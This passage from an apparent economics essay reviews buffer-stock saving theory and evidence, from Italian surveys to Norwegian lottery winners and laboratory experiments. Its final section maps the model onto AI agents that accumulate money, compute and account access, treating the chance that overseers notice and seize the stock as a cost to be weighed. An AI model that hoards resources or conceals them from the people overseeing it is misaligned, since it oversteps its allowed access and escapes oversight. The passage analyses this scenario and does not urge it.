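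Maximum likelihood uses more of the data, and Cheng and Toda recommend it for choosing between models. By this measure, the bottom row fits best and the second row fits almost as well. A statistical test does not clearly distinguish between them, although they imply 10.5 and 7.4 years of earnings. Both produce fewer extreme changes in earnings than the data contain. Cheng and Toda also treat every short-lived change in reported earnings as real, which overstates the risk to the extent that people misreported their earnings.

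Calibration gives less wealth than maximum likelihood in every row, but this does not always hold. When Cheng and Toda earlier matched 18 statistics of earnings changes and ignored earnings levels, the middle two processes implied more than twice as much wealth as they did under maximum likelihood. Crawley and colleagues (2026) likewise found that estimates of income risk depend on which statistics economists match and how they weight them, because the standard income processes are too simple.

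### What the estimates imply about wealth targets

None of these shares by itself shows that households have a wealth target. Take the savers with exponential utility from the earlier example, whose income averages 100. They save about 40 a year when their permanent income shocks have a standard deviation of 10, and about 13 when it is 8. If both groups start with nothing, after twenty years the riskier group will hold about 800 on average and the other about 260. A regression would find a strong effect of risk on wealth and would attribute two thirds of the riskier group's wealth to its extra risk. Yet neither group has a target, and both would keep accumulating wealth for as long as they lived.

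Caballero's *Earnings Uncertainty and Aggregate Wealth Accumulation* assumes exponential utility and finds that precautionary saving could easily generate wealth equal to more than 60 percent of American net wealth, on top of ordinary saving for retirement. This total is finite because people in the model have finite lives. Real households do too, so finite wealth is poor evidence of a wealth target, whether it appears in the model or in a survey.

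Gourinchas and Parker estimated the discount rate from consumption data rather than assuming that young households are impatient relative to their income growth. A low enough estimate would have implied that the average household plans almost as if its income were certain, but the data implied a higher rate. Cheng and Toda assume that βR is below 1, which makes their saver's wealth finite in every row. Their results describe the size of the buffer stock but don't test whether real households meet the conditions for having one.

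Households may have a wealth target even if the estimate of what they hold against income risk is low. If Fulford is right that people save mainly against sudden expenses, they may still keep a buffer and rebuild it after each use. An unexpected bill of 1,000 reduces what a household can spend on everything else as much as losing 1,000 of income would.

The size of households' response to income risk is more informative than its direction, because both patient and impatient savers should hold more wealth when their permanent income is riskier. Patient people who start saving for retirement early should add a lot, whereas impatience limits how much buffer-stock savers add. Carroll and Samwick (1997), in *The Nature of Precautionary Wealth*, found that American households with riskier incomes do hold more wealth, but that the difference is smaller than the patient version of the life-cycle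 model implies. They concluded that people behave like buffer-stock savers for most of their working lives. This evidence is indirect, because the estimated response could also be weaker if risk is measured with error or if cautious people choose safe jobs. A more direct test is to follow the same households over time and see whether those with unusually large buffers run them down.

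## Whether households return to a wealth target

If households have a wealth target, those above it should expect their ratio of wealth to permanent income to fall, and those below it should expect it to rise. Precautionary saving alone does not imply this pattern, since savers with exponential utility and patient people saving for retirement also save more when income is riskier.

To test the prediction, economists need to know each household's target, which depends on its patience, its prudence and the risks it faces. Surveys rarely measure any of these well. A group of economists in Italy and the United States therefore used a more direct measure of the target, the amount Italian households said they needed in savings.

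### The first Italian test

Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri (2008), in *A Direct Test of the Buffer-Stock Model of Saving*, used the Bank of Italy's household surveys of 2002 and 2004. Interviewers asked people how much savings they and their families needed for unexpected events, such as a loss of earnings or health problems. Jappelli and colleagues treated the answer as the household's target. Among 5,911 households whose head was between 20 and 50, the median answer was €25,000, or slightly more than a year's permanent income. Three quarters of the households had less financial wealth than they said they needed, but only 28 percent had less total wealth than they said they needed.

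The surveys recorded what households owned and spent, but not how they expected their wealth to change. The budget equation fills this gap. It implies that an extra unit of cash on hand shrinks by next year, on average and relative to permanent income, only if the household spends a share s of it that exceeds the slope of Carroll's break-even line:

s > 1 − 1/k

Here k is again the average of R/G. Jappelli and colleagues estimated s by comparing households at different distances from their stated targets, m*:

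s = Cov(m − m*, c) / Cov(m − m*, m)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high in the same households. The estimate of s was 0.012, so an extra €1,000 of cash on hand went with only about €12 of extra spending a year. When the researchers simulated buffer-stock savers, s was 0.62 with standard parameter values and 0.46 with values chosen for Italy. They concluded that a realistic buffer-stock model was unlikely to produce a value below 0.4.

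Some groups seemed more likely than others to be buffer-stock savers, because they faced more risk or were less patient. To measure patience, Jappelli and colleagues used an earlier survey that asked people how much they would pay to receive a €5,000 prize at once instead of a year later. The average answer was €150, or 3 percent. None of the groups came close to the simulated values:

| Group | Estimate of s |
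|---|---|
| All households | 0.012 |
| Head aged 20 to 30 | 0.020 |
| Self-employed | 0.008 |
| Employees | 0.017 |
| Business owners | 0.009 |
| One earner | 0.013 |
| Would pay more than 3 percent to avoid a year's wait | 0.011 |

Survey errors are unlikely to explain the result. They would have to account for about 95 percent of the variation in recorded cash on hand, but checks on the survey suggest that they account for less than 20 percent of the variation in income and wealth.

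The estimate is stronger evidence against the simulated speed of adjustment than against the existence of a target. If income grows by 1.5 percent, as Jappelli and colleagues assumed for Italy, a target requires s to exceed about 0.035. The estimate is below even this much weaker requirement. But if households expected growth of 4 percent, the limit would be only 0.011, and an s of 0.012 would be just above it, although wealth would then return to the target extremely slowly.

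The comparison also treats every euro above the stated need as surplus. Suppose a family says it needs 25,000 euros for emergencies and owns a flat worth 200,000. The main estimate counts the flat as cash on hand, which puts the family at least 175,000 above its target, even though it has no reason to sell its home and spend the money. Jappelli and colleagues also tried counting only part of the value of property, but even a quarter of this flat would be twice what the family says it needs. Their test is therefore evidence against a model in which all wealth is a buffer, but is less informative about the money households set aside for emergencies.

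### A second test with the opposite result

Jappelli and Pistaferri (2023), in *Permanent Income Shocks, Target Wealth, and the Wealth Gap*, found support for the buffer-stock model in six rounds of the same survey, from 2002 to 2016. They followed households from one interview to the next, usually two years later, and counted only financial assets and a month's income as cash on hand.

They first checked whether the amount people say they need moves in proportion to permanent income, as a target ratio implies. They estimated that a permanent 10 percent rise in income raises the stated need by about 8 percent, which is statistically compatible with the predicted 10 percent. Temporary changes in income had little effect. But in two variants of the analysis the estimate fell to 6 and 7 percent, significantly different from 10 at the 5 percent level. People might also name some number of months'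 pay without trying to save it.

The second part of the paper therefore examines what households did. It relates the change in cash on hand, W, to the gap between W and the stated need, W*, at the previous interview:

log(Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁) = constant + b·log(Wₜ₋₁ / W*ₜ₋₁)

The estimate of b was −0.21, so households closed about a fifth of the gap between interviews. At this pace, half of a gap closes in about six years, and nearly a third remains after ten. The same regression on simulated buffer-stock savers gave values between −0.16 and −0.26, depending on their preferences and the interest rate. The published article, Jappelli and Pistaferri (2025), also reports that households adjust at about the speed simulations predict.

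It is less clear which households adjust. In a working paper with the same title, Jappelli and Pistaferri (2020) measured the gap as a multiple of yearly consumption instead of in logarithms, and the pattern was reversed:

| Share of the gap closed between interviews | All households | Households above their stated need | Households below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap as a multiple of consumption (2020) | 59% | 111% | −8% |
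| Gap in logarithms (2023) | 21% | 11% | 29% |

In the 2020 version, households with too much wealth ran it down within about two years, while those with too little fell slightly further behind. In the 2023 version, those with too little adjusted faster.

The choice of units can do this. Suppose two households each say they need 20,000 euros. One increases its wealth from 1,000 to 2,000, which closes 5 percent of its gap in euros but 23 percent in logarithms. The other reduces its wealth from 100,000 to 70,000, which closes 38 percent of its gap in euros but 22 percent in logarithms. Logarithms make changes in small balances look larger. Jappelli and Pistaferri count it as support for the model that the simulated savers also adjusted faster from below, but they used logarithms for the simulation too.

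The estimate of b can be negative even if households are not aiming for the amount they named, because errors in reported wealth can look like movement toward it. Suppose a household always has 10,000 in the bank and says it needs 20,000. If it mistakenly reports 5,000 at one interview and the correct amount at the next, it will seem to have closed part of its gap. Jappelli and Pistaferri reduced this problem by using gaps from an earlier interview to predict the current ones. This moved the estimate closer to zero, to −0.135, which means that a gap takes almost ten years to halve. This estimate is the fairer one to compare with the simulations, where wealth is measured without error. It implies slightly slower adjustment than the slowest simulation, but the difference is within the margin of error.

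Real fluctuations could also produce a negative b if a household's balance tends to return to its usual level, even if that level has nothing to do with the need it stated. The constant in the regression also allows for this, since households could all be settling at, say, half of what they say they need. Many do seem to settle below their stated need. The online appendix to Jappelli and Pistaferri shows that 70 percent of households were below it in the surveys from 2002 to 2012. The figure was 61 percent in 2014 and 2016, when the question no longer mentioned uncertain earnings. Over the whole period, the median household had about €9,000, while the median stated need was about €20,000.

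The second test is fairly good evidence that households' liquid wealth tends to return to some level, and weaker evidence that this level is the one households name. Jappelli and Pistaferri attribute the difference from the first test to their better data, which let them follow more households over time and avoid estimating each one's permanent income. Leaving out property probably mattered too.

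### Consumption and wealth over working life

Consumption data alone do not show whether people have a wealth target. Consumption follows income over much of working life, as buffer-stock models predict, and economists had earlier relied on this pattern as evidence of a target. But the pattern also appears in models of hyperbolic discounting, in which people give the present much more weight than any later date, and growing families could explain part of it.

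Wealth data distinguish between the theories more clearly, because a young buffer-stock saver's ratio of wealth to income should stay roughly constant. Jappelli and colleagues tested this on almost 60,000 Italian households surveyed between 1989 and 2002. From the early twenties to age 50, the median ratio of cash on hand to permanent income rose from about 2 to 6 when they included all property, and from 1.5 to 3 when they included only a quarter of it. They concluded that impatience is weaker, relative to prudence, than buffer-stock models assume, and that young Italians save early for a home or retirement.

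This is strong evidence against a constant target for total wealth. But even the narrower measure rises when someone buys a house and pays off the mortgage, so we cannot tell from it whether people's emergency savings were growing.

Carroll's 1997 article, *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis*, notes that a single household's wealth changes unpredictably, yet the typical wealth of people at each age has been stable over time. A wealth target would explain this stability, because households above it would draw down their wealth and households below it would save more. Saving for retirement would also explain it if each generation has similar incomes and preferences.

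### Windfalls and expected changes in income

A lottery prize comes close to an ideal experiment because it gives a household extra wealth without changing its future earnings. If the household was near its target, it should spend the prize over the next few years until its wealth returns to that target. A patient saver without a precautionary motive would spend only a few percent of the prize a year.

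In *MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets*, Fagereng, Holm and Natvik (2021) used tax and bank records to work out how much winners of more than 20,000 lottery prizes in Norway spent. About 70 percent of adults there play the state company's lotteries in a year. Winners spent about half of a prize in the calendar year they won it and about 90 percent within five years. They first put most of the unspent money in bank deposits, then gradually drew these down.

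This is close to what a buffer-stock model predicts. In one of Carroll's 2001 simulations, savers spent an average of 36 percent of an extra unit of resources. If they spent 36 percent of what remained of a prize each year, they would spend 89 percent of it in five years. The first-year figure in Norway is higher, but it ranges from 35 to 71 percent depending on how Fagereng and colleagues treat extreme cases.

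However, their measure of spending includes durable goods. A winner who buys a car still owns something valuable, so total wealth falls by less than the bank balance does. People who won less than about $2,000 spent all of it within the year, while those who won more than about $8,300 spent less than half. Earlier research found that Dutch households that had won €12,500 changed their consumption little.

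The Norwegian winners ran down their extra wealth much faster than the Italian households that had more than they said they needed. After the first year, winners used up roughly a third of the remaining prize money each year. In the 2023 Italian estimates, households above their stated need closed only 11 percent of the gap in two years. A windfall raises a household above its usual wealth, whereas many of the Italians may have had more than their emergency needs because they were also saving for something else.

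People's responses to foreseeable income changes are harder to reconcile with the theory. A buffer-stock saver should adjust her spending when she learns of a change and use her savings to avoid a sudden jump when it happens. The United States announced its 2008 tax rebates in advance, but Fagereng and colleagues cite estimates that households spent 50 to 90 percent of the money within three months of receiving it. In Deaton's model, people who had run out of savings would behave this way because they could not spend the money before it arrived.

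Unemployment benefits provide a more demanding test, because people who know that their benefits will soon end can save for it. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel studied American bank records for their 2019 article *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* and found that spending fell by about 12 percent when benefits ran out, although recipients could have known the date months ahead. Rational savers who cannot borrow would have cut back earlier and kept more in reserve. Ganong and Noel found that models with short-sighted or present-biased households fit the data better. Such households may still rebuild their savings, but they don't prepare for a bad year as carefully as the savers in Carroll's and Deaton's models.

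During the pandemic, American households received relief payments in 2020 and 2021 and had fewer opportunities to spend, so their savings rose above the earlier trend. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated in 2024 that these excess savings peaked at about $2.1 trillion in August 2021 and were gone by March 2024. The direction and speed of the decline both fit a return to normal buffers. But the estimate depends on how much people would have saved without the pandemic, and a national total cannot show whether the households with the largest surpluses were the ones that ran them down. Rising prices also forced some people to use savings they would have preferred to keep.

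### Wealthy households with little cash

In the models described so far, wealth is a single asset that people can spend at any time, so someone with a house worth several years' income should be well protected and spend only a small part of a windfall. Many homeowners spend more. In *The Wealthy Hand-to-Mouth* (2014), Greg Kaplan, Giovanni Violante and Justin Weidner estimated that about a third of American households have almost no liquid wealth, such as cash and bank deposits. Most of these households are not poor, but their wealth is in houses or retirement accounts that are costly to sell or draw on.

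A model with two assets can explain why a rich household still responds strongly to small changes in its income. Suppose money in a house or a pension earns 4 percentage points more a year than money in the bank, but withdrawing it costs 5,000. A household with 100,000 invested this way gains 4,000 a year by leaving it there. When an unexpected bill of 1,500 arrives, the household would rather cut spending for a few months than pay 5,000 to reach the money. Only its liquid wealth works as a buffer, so any wealth target should be for liquid wealth.

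The lottery data support this distinction. Fagereng and colleagues compared winners, controlling for their full balance sheets, income and education. Winners with more liquid assets spent a smaller share of the prize in the first year, but net wealth made no difference after controlling for liquid assets. The oldest quarter of winners also spent 15 cents less of each dollar won than the youngest quarter.

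Buffer-stock models predict that people spend less of a windfall when they already have a comfortable reserve. Fagereng and colleagues' finding that prize winners with more liquid assets spent less of their winnings supports this central prediction. The same pattern could appear if people who like to spend keep little in the bank and would spend just as much of a prize with a full buffer. Fagereng and colleagues think this is unlikely, because wealth and education should also reflect such differences in character, and neither predicted how much winners spent. Liquid assets still mattered when they controlled for how closely each household's spending had followed its income in the past.

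Fagereng and colleagues built a two-asset model of saving over a lifetime that reproduces how lottery winners' spending changes from year to year and how it varies with liquid assets and age. But the model cannot explain why average spending in the first year is so high. Many winners with ample liquid assets still spent close to half of a large prize within the year, so a shortage of cash cannot be the whole explanation.

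A target for liquid wealth also implies much less than a target for total wealth. A family could keep two months' pay in the bank for thirty years while its house and pension grew to many times its income. To match the behaviour of older winners, Fagereng and colleagues had to assume that people care more about leaving a bequest as they get richer. In Ma and Toda's model of people who value wealth for its own sake, such a motive can make the rich accumulate without limit, even if they are impatient.

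## Simple saving rules and how hard they are to learn

Buffer-stock models assume that a saver knows the best amount to spend at every level of wealth. Economists could not calculate this for realistic income risk until the 1980s, and Carroll contrasts the mathematics required with the "mathematical imbecility of most actual consumers". People may still keep their wealth near a target if a simple rule works almost as well as the optimal one and they can find that simple rule.

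### Why the optimal rule has no formula

Take the saver from the first worked example, who has logarithmic utility, no impatience and no interest, and earns 50 or 150 next year with equal chance. If next year is her last, the Euler equation is quadratic, and the best amount to spend out of cash on hand m is

C(m) = [3m + 300 − √(m² + 200m + 30,000)] / 4

With 100 in hand she spends 88.8 and saves 11.2, as before. Now give her one more year to live. What she should spend today depends on what she will spend next year after each income draw, so her Euler equation contains this formula twice:

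1/c = ½ · [1/C(m − c + 50) + 1/C(m − c + 150)]

The unknown c now appears inside two square roots, and no simple rearrangement isolates it. Each further year makes the equation more complicated. With higher risk aversion and more possible incomes, there is usually no convenient formula for c even in the second-to-last year.

Backward induction, which Deaton used for his model, finds the spending rule numerically instead of with formulas. Suppose the saver with two years to come has 100, and the computer tries spending of c = 90. She would then have 60 or 160 next year and spend 66.6 or 121.0. Her marginal utility is 0.0111 today and would average 0.0116 next year, so 90 is too much. The two are equal when she spends about 87.5 today. The computer repeats this search for a list of values of m, joins the results with straight lines, and uses the resulting rule to solve the year before.

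Drawing straight lines between the exact answers introduces small errors. The line between the answers at 100 and 150 gives spending of 102.2 at 125, where the formula gives 102.3. Such errors can matter if the listed points are too far apart, as Cafiero and colleagues found when they recalculated Deaton and Laroque's commodity prices.

As in Deaton's model, the rules converge if the saver is impatient enough. In Carroll's model, everyone with more than about ten years left follows almost the same rule, so a person would need to learn only one.

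### Rules that come close

Deaton suggested a rule simple enough for people to have arrived at by trial and error, in which they spend everything up to their average income and 30 percent of anything above it. He tested it on the saver from his main example, whose income averages 100. With 120 in hand, she spends 106 under the rule, while the optimum is about 105. She never spends less than the optimum under the rule, so her buffer is slightly smaller than is optimal. Yet when Deaton plotted expected lifetime utility under the rule and under the optimal policy, he could see no difference.

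He also found that spending half of the excess instead of 30 percent is slightly worse, and that spending exactly one's income every year is a good deal worse. Even then, the saver would make a one-time payment of only about a tenth of a year's income to learn the optimal rule. The amount is small because halving the standard deviation of her consumption is worth only about 1.1 percent of consumption a year to her, and she discounts future years heavily.

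The worst rule Deaton tried, though it sounds the most prudent, is never to spend more than average income, however much one has saved. At 5 percent interest, the wealth of a person who follows it would eventually grow without limit, because she would never spend the interest. She has the same preferences as the saver who keeps a buffer of 7, and she would be better off with no savings at all.

Deaton's good rules do well partly because small mistakes near an optimum reduce utility very little. In the two-period example, the saver should put aside 11.2. If she saves 5 too little, she loses as much utility as if she had consumed 0.3 less this year. If she saves 10 too little, the loss is 1.3, so doubling the mistake roughly quadruples it.

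Todd Allen and Carroll studied an even simpler family of rules in 2001. Measure everything in years of average income, so that average income is 1. The saver spends

c = 1 + b·(m − m*)

or all her cash if that is less. The number m* is her target. When she has exactly m*, she spends 1, which is what she expects to earn, so with no interest she expects no change. The slope b determines how quickly she returns to the target. At b = 0.25, she closes a quarter of any gap each year, on average.

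Allen and Carroll modeled a saver who cannot borrow, earns no interest and has β = 0.95 and γ = 3. Her income is 0.7, 1 or 1.3, with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent. They asked how much wealth she would give up to keep using the optimal rule instead of having to use another rule forever. To avoid the best linear rule, with b = 0.233 and m* = 1.243, she would give up 0.003, which is a one-time payment of 150 for someone who earns 50,000 a year. To avoid having to spend everything every year, she would give up 0.57, or 28,500. This is much more than in Deaton's example because her income is almost twice as variable and she discounts the future about half as much.

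### Learning by trial and error

A saving rule with two numbers looks learnable. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that people could find nearly optimal behaviour through practice, much as a good pool player predicts where the balls will go without knowing mechanics. Allen and Carroll tested this idea with 1,000 simulated consumers.

Each consumer considers 400 rules, made up of 20 slopes and 20 targets. She lives by a rule for a number of years, adding up her utility and discounting later years as usual. Then she returns to her original savings and tries the same rule again with new income draws. After several trials she averages the totals and moves on to the next rule. At the end she adopts the rule with the highest average. Allen and Carroll count a rule as good if its one-off cost is below 5 percent of a year's income, a standard that 20 of the 400 rules meet. The results for consumers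 who start each trial without savings include these:

| Years per trial | Trials of each rule | Total years of experience | Share who choose a good rule | Average cost of the chosen rule, in percent of a year's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4,000 | 7% | 28.9 |
| 10 | 200 | 800,000 | 13% | 13.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 1,600,000 | 53% | 6.0 |
| 50 | 1 | 20,000 | 24% | 17.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 200,000 | 46% | 7.4 |
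| 50 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 68% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 200 | 4,000,000 | 86% | 2.8 |

A consumer who picked a saving rule at random would have a 5 percent chance of getting a good one, and four thousand years of experience would raise that chance to 7 percent.

Luck affects utility far more than the differences between rules do. If the consumer has no savings and draws the low income in the first year, her utility that year is 0.52 lower than with a normal income. A rule that barely counts as "good" gives her only about 0.05 less than the optimum over her whole life. One bad year can therefore make an excellent rule look terrible. Following the rule for longer does not fix this, because the fiftieth year counts for only about 8 percent as much as the first. To judge the rule, she would have to go back and start again, which no real person can do.

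Short trials have a different problem. Wealth left at the end doesn't count, so rules that run it down look better than they are. Running more trials makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Among consumers who start each ten-year trial with savings of 2, the share who choose a good rule falls from 38 percent with ten trials of each rule to 18 percent with 200.

A cleverer search would not need to test all 400 rules, but Allen and Carroll point out that comparing even four rules, with 50 trials of 50 years each, takes 10,000 years. If each period were two weeks instead of a year, the most reliable search in the table would still take more than 150,000 years.

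Carroll expects the basic conclusion to hold up, because an efficient trial-and-error method would also be a breakthrough in solving such problems on computers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the simulated consumer judges a rule only by the total utility it brings her, when she could also learn from each year separately.

### Learning from others and from last year's mistake

If one person needs a million years to find a good rule, a million people gain the same amount of experience in a single year. Allen and Carroll thought this shared experience was the most promising explanation for how households come to hold buffers. The advice in financial guides to keep a reserve may come from it. But Allen and Carroll warned that copying others does not always lead a population to the best choice, because people see what others do but not everything those others know.

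Howitt and Özak, in *Adaptive Consumption Behavior*, found a much faster way for one person to learn. Their consumer also uses a linear rule, but she corrects it every year instead of comparing hundreds of alternatives. She asks whether, looking back, she spent the right amount last year:

error = β·u′(this year's consumption) − u′(last year's consumption)

If the error is positive, an extra unit would have been worth more to her this year than last year, so she spent too much last year and revises her rule to spend less. If it is negative, she revises the rule to spend more. This is the Euler equation with one actual outcome in place of the average over all possible ones.

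The consumer can learn from experience without knowing the probabilities of different incomes. Suppose β = 0.95, γ = 3 and she consumed 1 last year. If consumption falls to 0.8 this year, the error is 0.86. If it rises to 1.2, the error is −0.45. When both happen equally often, the average error is positive, so she learns to save more as a precaution.

Howitt and Özak ran 20,000 simulations for each combination of preferences, using Allen and Carroll's income process and starting from random rules. The average loss fell to about 2 percent of consumption after 10 years and about 1 percent after 25. Within 500 years, more than 90 percent of consumers had a rule with a loss of less than 0.5 percent.

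That last standard is looser than Allen and Carroll's. A permanent loss of 0.5 percent is worth about a tenth of one year's consumption at β = 0.95, while their limit is a twentieth. But this cannot explain the gap between 500 years and 4 million. The figures for 10 and 25 years matter more for a real person, and they suggest that she could learn a decent rule within a working life but would need luck to learn a very good one.

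The method also requires the consumer to know how her marginal utility changes with consumption, and to invert a small matrix when she adjusts the two numbers in her rule. Howitt and Özak show that a simpler version still works, though generally at a different speed. *Optimal consumption under uncertainty, liquidity constraints, and bounded rationality* (2013) proves that a class of such methods has a single stable resting point, which is optimal.

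Copying speeds up learning further. When Howitt and Özak placed consumers in a circle and let them mix their own revised rule with their neighbours', some populations reached the 0.5 percent standard in under 100 years, even though consumers did not try to copy whoever was doing best. However, *Learning the Optimal Buffer-Stock Consumption Rule of Carroll* (2013) found in simulations that neither adaptive learning nor imitation was enough, and that consumers did better when they formed expectations from a mental model of their situation. Whether imitation helps seems to depend on what people copy and how they learned it.

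Some people may never start learning. In all but one of Howitt and Özak's parameter settings, spending everything reduces welfare less than the sensible-looking linear rules do on average. Someone who spends everything and tries a random alternative will therefore often do worse and may go back to her old habit. This trap depends on fairly mild income risk, because spending everything greatly reduces welfare when income can fall close to zero. Learning is also slower under such severe risk, taking nearly twice as long when the worst income is a tenth of normal.

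Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig had already tried machine learning on the problem in 1999, with poor results. They used a classifier system, an artificial-intelligence method that keeps a score for each of several rules. After using a rule, the system moves that rule's score towards the utility just received plus the discounted score of the rule used next. They simplified the problem to two levels of consumption and three levels of wealth. Even so, the rule "always spend everything" survived in the long run, although the optimal rule was available. Allen and Carroll blame the scoring method, which does not make the comparisons that backward induction requires. The failure is therefore better evidence about that method than about machine learning in general.

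### Saving in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can show what people do when the researcher knows the right answer. In *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings*, Duffy and Orland (2025) had 150 students at the University of California, Irvine, make saving decisions over three-period "lives". Income averaged 70 points, ranging from 35 to 105 for 100 of the students and from 60 to 80 for the other 50. Each student played 15 lives in which they could borrow in the second period and 15 in which they could not.

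The researchers converted consumption into money with a logarithmic formula, so every student had the same reason to be prudent. There was no interest and no discounting. The students could always borrow in the first period, but only against income that was certain to arrive.

Theory predicts more first-period saving when income is more variable, and also when the student knows she will be unable to borrow later. Duffy and Orland's fitted saving functions imply roughly these averages:

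| Income range | Borrowing in the second period | Best average saving in the first period | Actual average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 105 | Possible | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 35 to 105 | Impossible | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| 60 to 80 | Possible | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 60 to 80 | Impossible | 0.8 | −0.5 |

More variable income raised first-period saving by about 7 points, compared with the 4 or so that theory predicts, and the effect was clearly distinguishable from chance. The coming ban on borrowing did not raise saving. But theory predicted that the ban would add only about 1 point with variable income and less than half a point with steady income, and Duffy and Orland acknowledge that they had too few students to detect an effect that small. Their result is therefore good evidence that people save against income risk, but weak evidence that they ignore future borrowing limits.

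Their main explanation for the missing effect is that many students disliked debt. Students saved in 69 to 85 percent of cases where saving was the best choice, but borrowed in only 52 to 63 percent of cases where borrowing was best. Someone who already avoids debt has little reason to react to a ban on borrowing. In the second period, students saved too much in all four conditions, partly because the ban prevented the opposite mistake.

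Students who did better on a four-question test of reflective thinking made smaller mistakes. Each additional correct answer was associated with first-period choices about 3.5 points closer to the optimum. Practice helped less, with errors shrinking by 13 to 26 percent over 15 lives, depending on the condition and the period.

Students may have improved slowly in part because their errors cost them so little. In the first period, their choices earned them 95 to 99 percent of the best possible payoff, and the average loss was at most 17 cents. As with the simple rules above, people can be quite far from the optimum without noticing much difference.

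People also got better with repetition in two other experiments that Duffy and Orland cite, one by Ballinger, Palumbo and Wilcox (2003) and one by Brown, Chua and Camerer (2009). Özak (2013) treats the second experiment as evidence that people learn to behave as if they had solved the problem. Howitt and Özak add that its participants learned more slowly when they could borrow more easily, as their own simulated consumers did. When borrowing is easy, people take longer to see the consequences of a bad saving rule.

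Duffy and Orland's design includes no impatience, and everyone spends whatever is left in the third period. It therefore tests the precautionary motive but cannot show whether people would run down a buffer that had grown too large.

### What mistakes do to the target

The linear rule makes it possible to work out how errors affect wealth. As in the first Italian test, wealth returns to its usual level only if the saver spends a large enough share b of each extra unit of cash. When income does not grow, the condition is

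b > 1 − 1/R

At 5 percent interest, a saver's wealth target is stable only if b, the share she spends of each extra dollar, is above 0.048. Deaton's rule is well above that minimum, with a b of 0.3 on cash above average income. A saver can therefore have a stable target without finding the optimal slope, as long as she spends noticeably more when she is richer.

Her mistakes still affect the size of the buffer and how much it varies. The next table uses Allen and Carroll's income process with no interest, and leaves aside years when the borrowing limit binds. The last column assumes she always spends 0.02 (2 percent of average income) less than her rule specifies.

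| Slope b | Years to close half a gap | Standard deviation of cash on hand | Rise in average wealth from underspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 6.6 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 0.233 | 2.6 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The rise in the last column is 0.02/b. If she underspends by a constant amount each year, her wealth rises only until her extra spending out of that wealth offsets the error. If she overspends by the same amount, her wealth falls, but not below zero when she cannot borrow. Random errors mostly make her wealth more variable. At b = 0.233, yearly spending mistakes with a standard deviation of 0.1 raise the standard deviation of cash on hand from 0.30 to 0.33 and leave its average unchanged.

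Limited computation can therefore lead people to hold too little wealth or too much. Deaton's rule produces slightly too little, and learning from short trials also tends to reduce wealth. People who never learn to stop spending everything have no buffer. But the students in Duffy and Orland's experiment saved too much when their income was highly variable.

Letting spending respond too little to wealth is a much more serious error. As b approaches zero, the gaps in the table take longer and longer to close, and the spread grows without limit. With a positive return, the target disappears before b reaches zero. The person who never spends more than her average income makes this mistake once she has some savings. She is impatient enough to want only a small buffer, but her rule makes her accumulate wealth without limit.

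## What impatience, income risk and consumption correspond to in an AI system

Some AI researchers argue that a capable AI system would gather resources in pursuit of almost any goal. Buffer-stock models give conditions under which a person stops accumulating wealth. To ask whether an AI system could meet these conditions, we need to know what corresponds to its consumption, income and impatience. The question concerns agents, meaning programs that act over a long period to achieve a goal. A chatbot that starts afresh with each question has no saving problem, because it carries no assets forward.

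### Matching the terms

These matches are an interpretation of the saving model and do not come from a study of AI systems.

| Term | For a household | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Goods and services it uses up | Resources it uses up for its goal |
| Assets | Savings | Money, computing power, access to accounts and tools |
| Income risk | Unemployment, illness | Budget cuts, outages, loss of access |
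| Return | Interest | What reinvested resources yield |
| Holding cost | Fees, decay | Ageing hardware, upkeep, the risk that someone notices the stock and seizes it |

What counts as consumption depends on the agent's goal. If an agent has to prove theorems, the computing time it spends on proofs is consumption, while the time it spends earning money to buy more computing time is investment, and the proceeds belong in R. The model fits poorly when an agent has to deliver a single result at the end, because the agent then has no yearly consumption to keep steady.

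The kind of income risk matters as much for an AI agent as it does for a person. An agent at risk of a one-day outage needs a day's reserve, but one that might permanently lose its budget is more like Carroll and Toche's worker, whose target wealth was 26 years of income at β = 0.96.

### How fast AI hardware loses value

Large technology companies write off AI chips and similar equipment over five or six years, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. In January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, explaining that technology was developing faster (quoted in Clapham, 2025, *Amazon’s AI Reality Check*). Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to 5.5 years the same month. That change cut Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley (2026) in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody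 Heard What He Said Next*.

The investor Michael Burry thinks a chip's real economic life is closer to two or three years, the National Law Review reports. The table spreads a chip's price evenly over its life and compares it with money that earns 4 percent.

| Life of the chip | Share of the price lost each year | First-year earnings needed to match money, after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 17% | 21% |
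| 5.5 years | 18% | 22% |
| 5 years | 20% | 24% |
| 2.5 years | 40% | 44% |

Accounting schedules do not determine what a chip is worth. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that even an H100, an older Nvidia chip, was worth more than a year earlier because computing power was scarce. If he is right, anyone who held one over that year gained. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays.

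Even the fastest of these depreciation rates would limit only a reserve held as chips. An agent that can hold money and rent computing power as needed avoids most of the loss, so depreciation affects what it holds in reserve more than how much.

The risk of discovery could limit the whole stock if the risk grows with the amount held. Suppose the yearly chance that someone notices and seizes everything is 1 percent for each $10,000 held, and the return is 4 percent. An agent with $10,000 can expect to have $10,296 next year, but one with $100,000 can expect only $93,600. If the chance were the same for every amount, it would only lower R.

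### Which goals imply prudence

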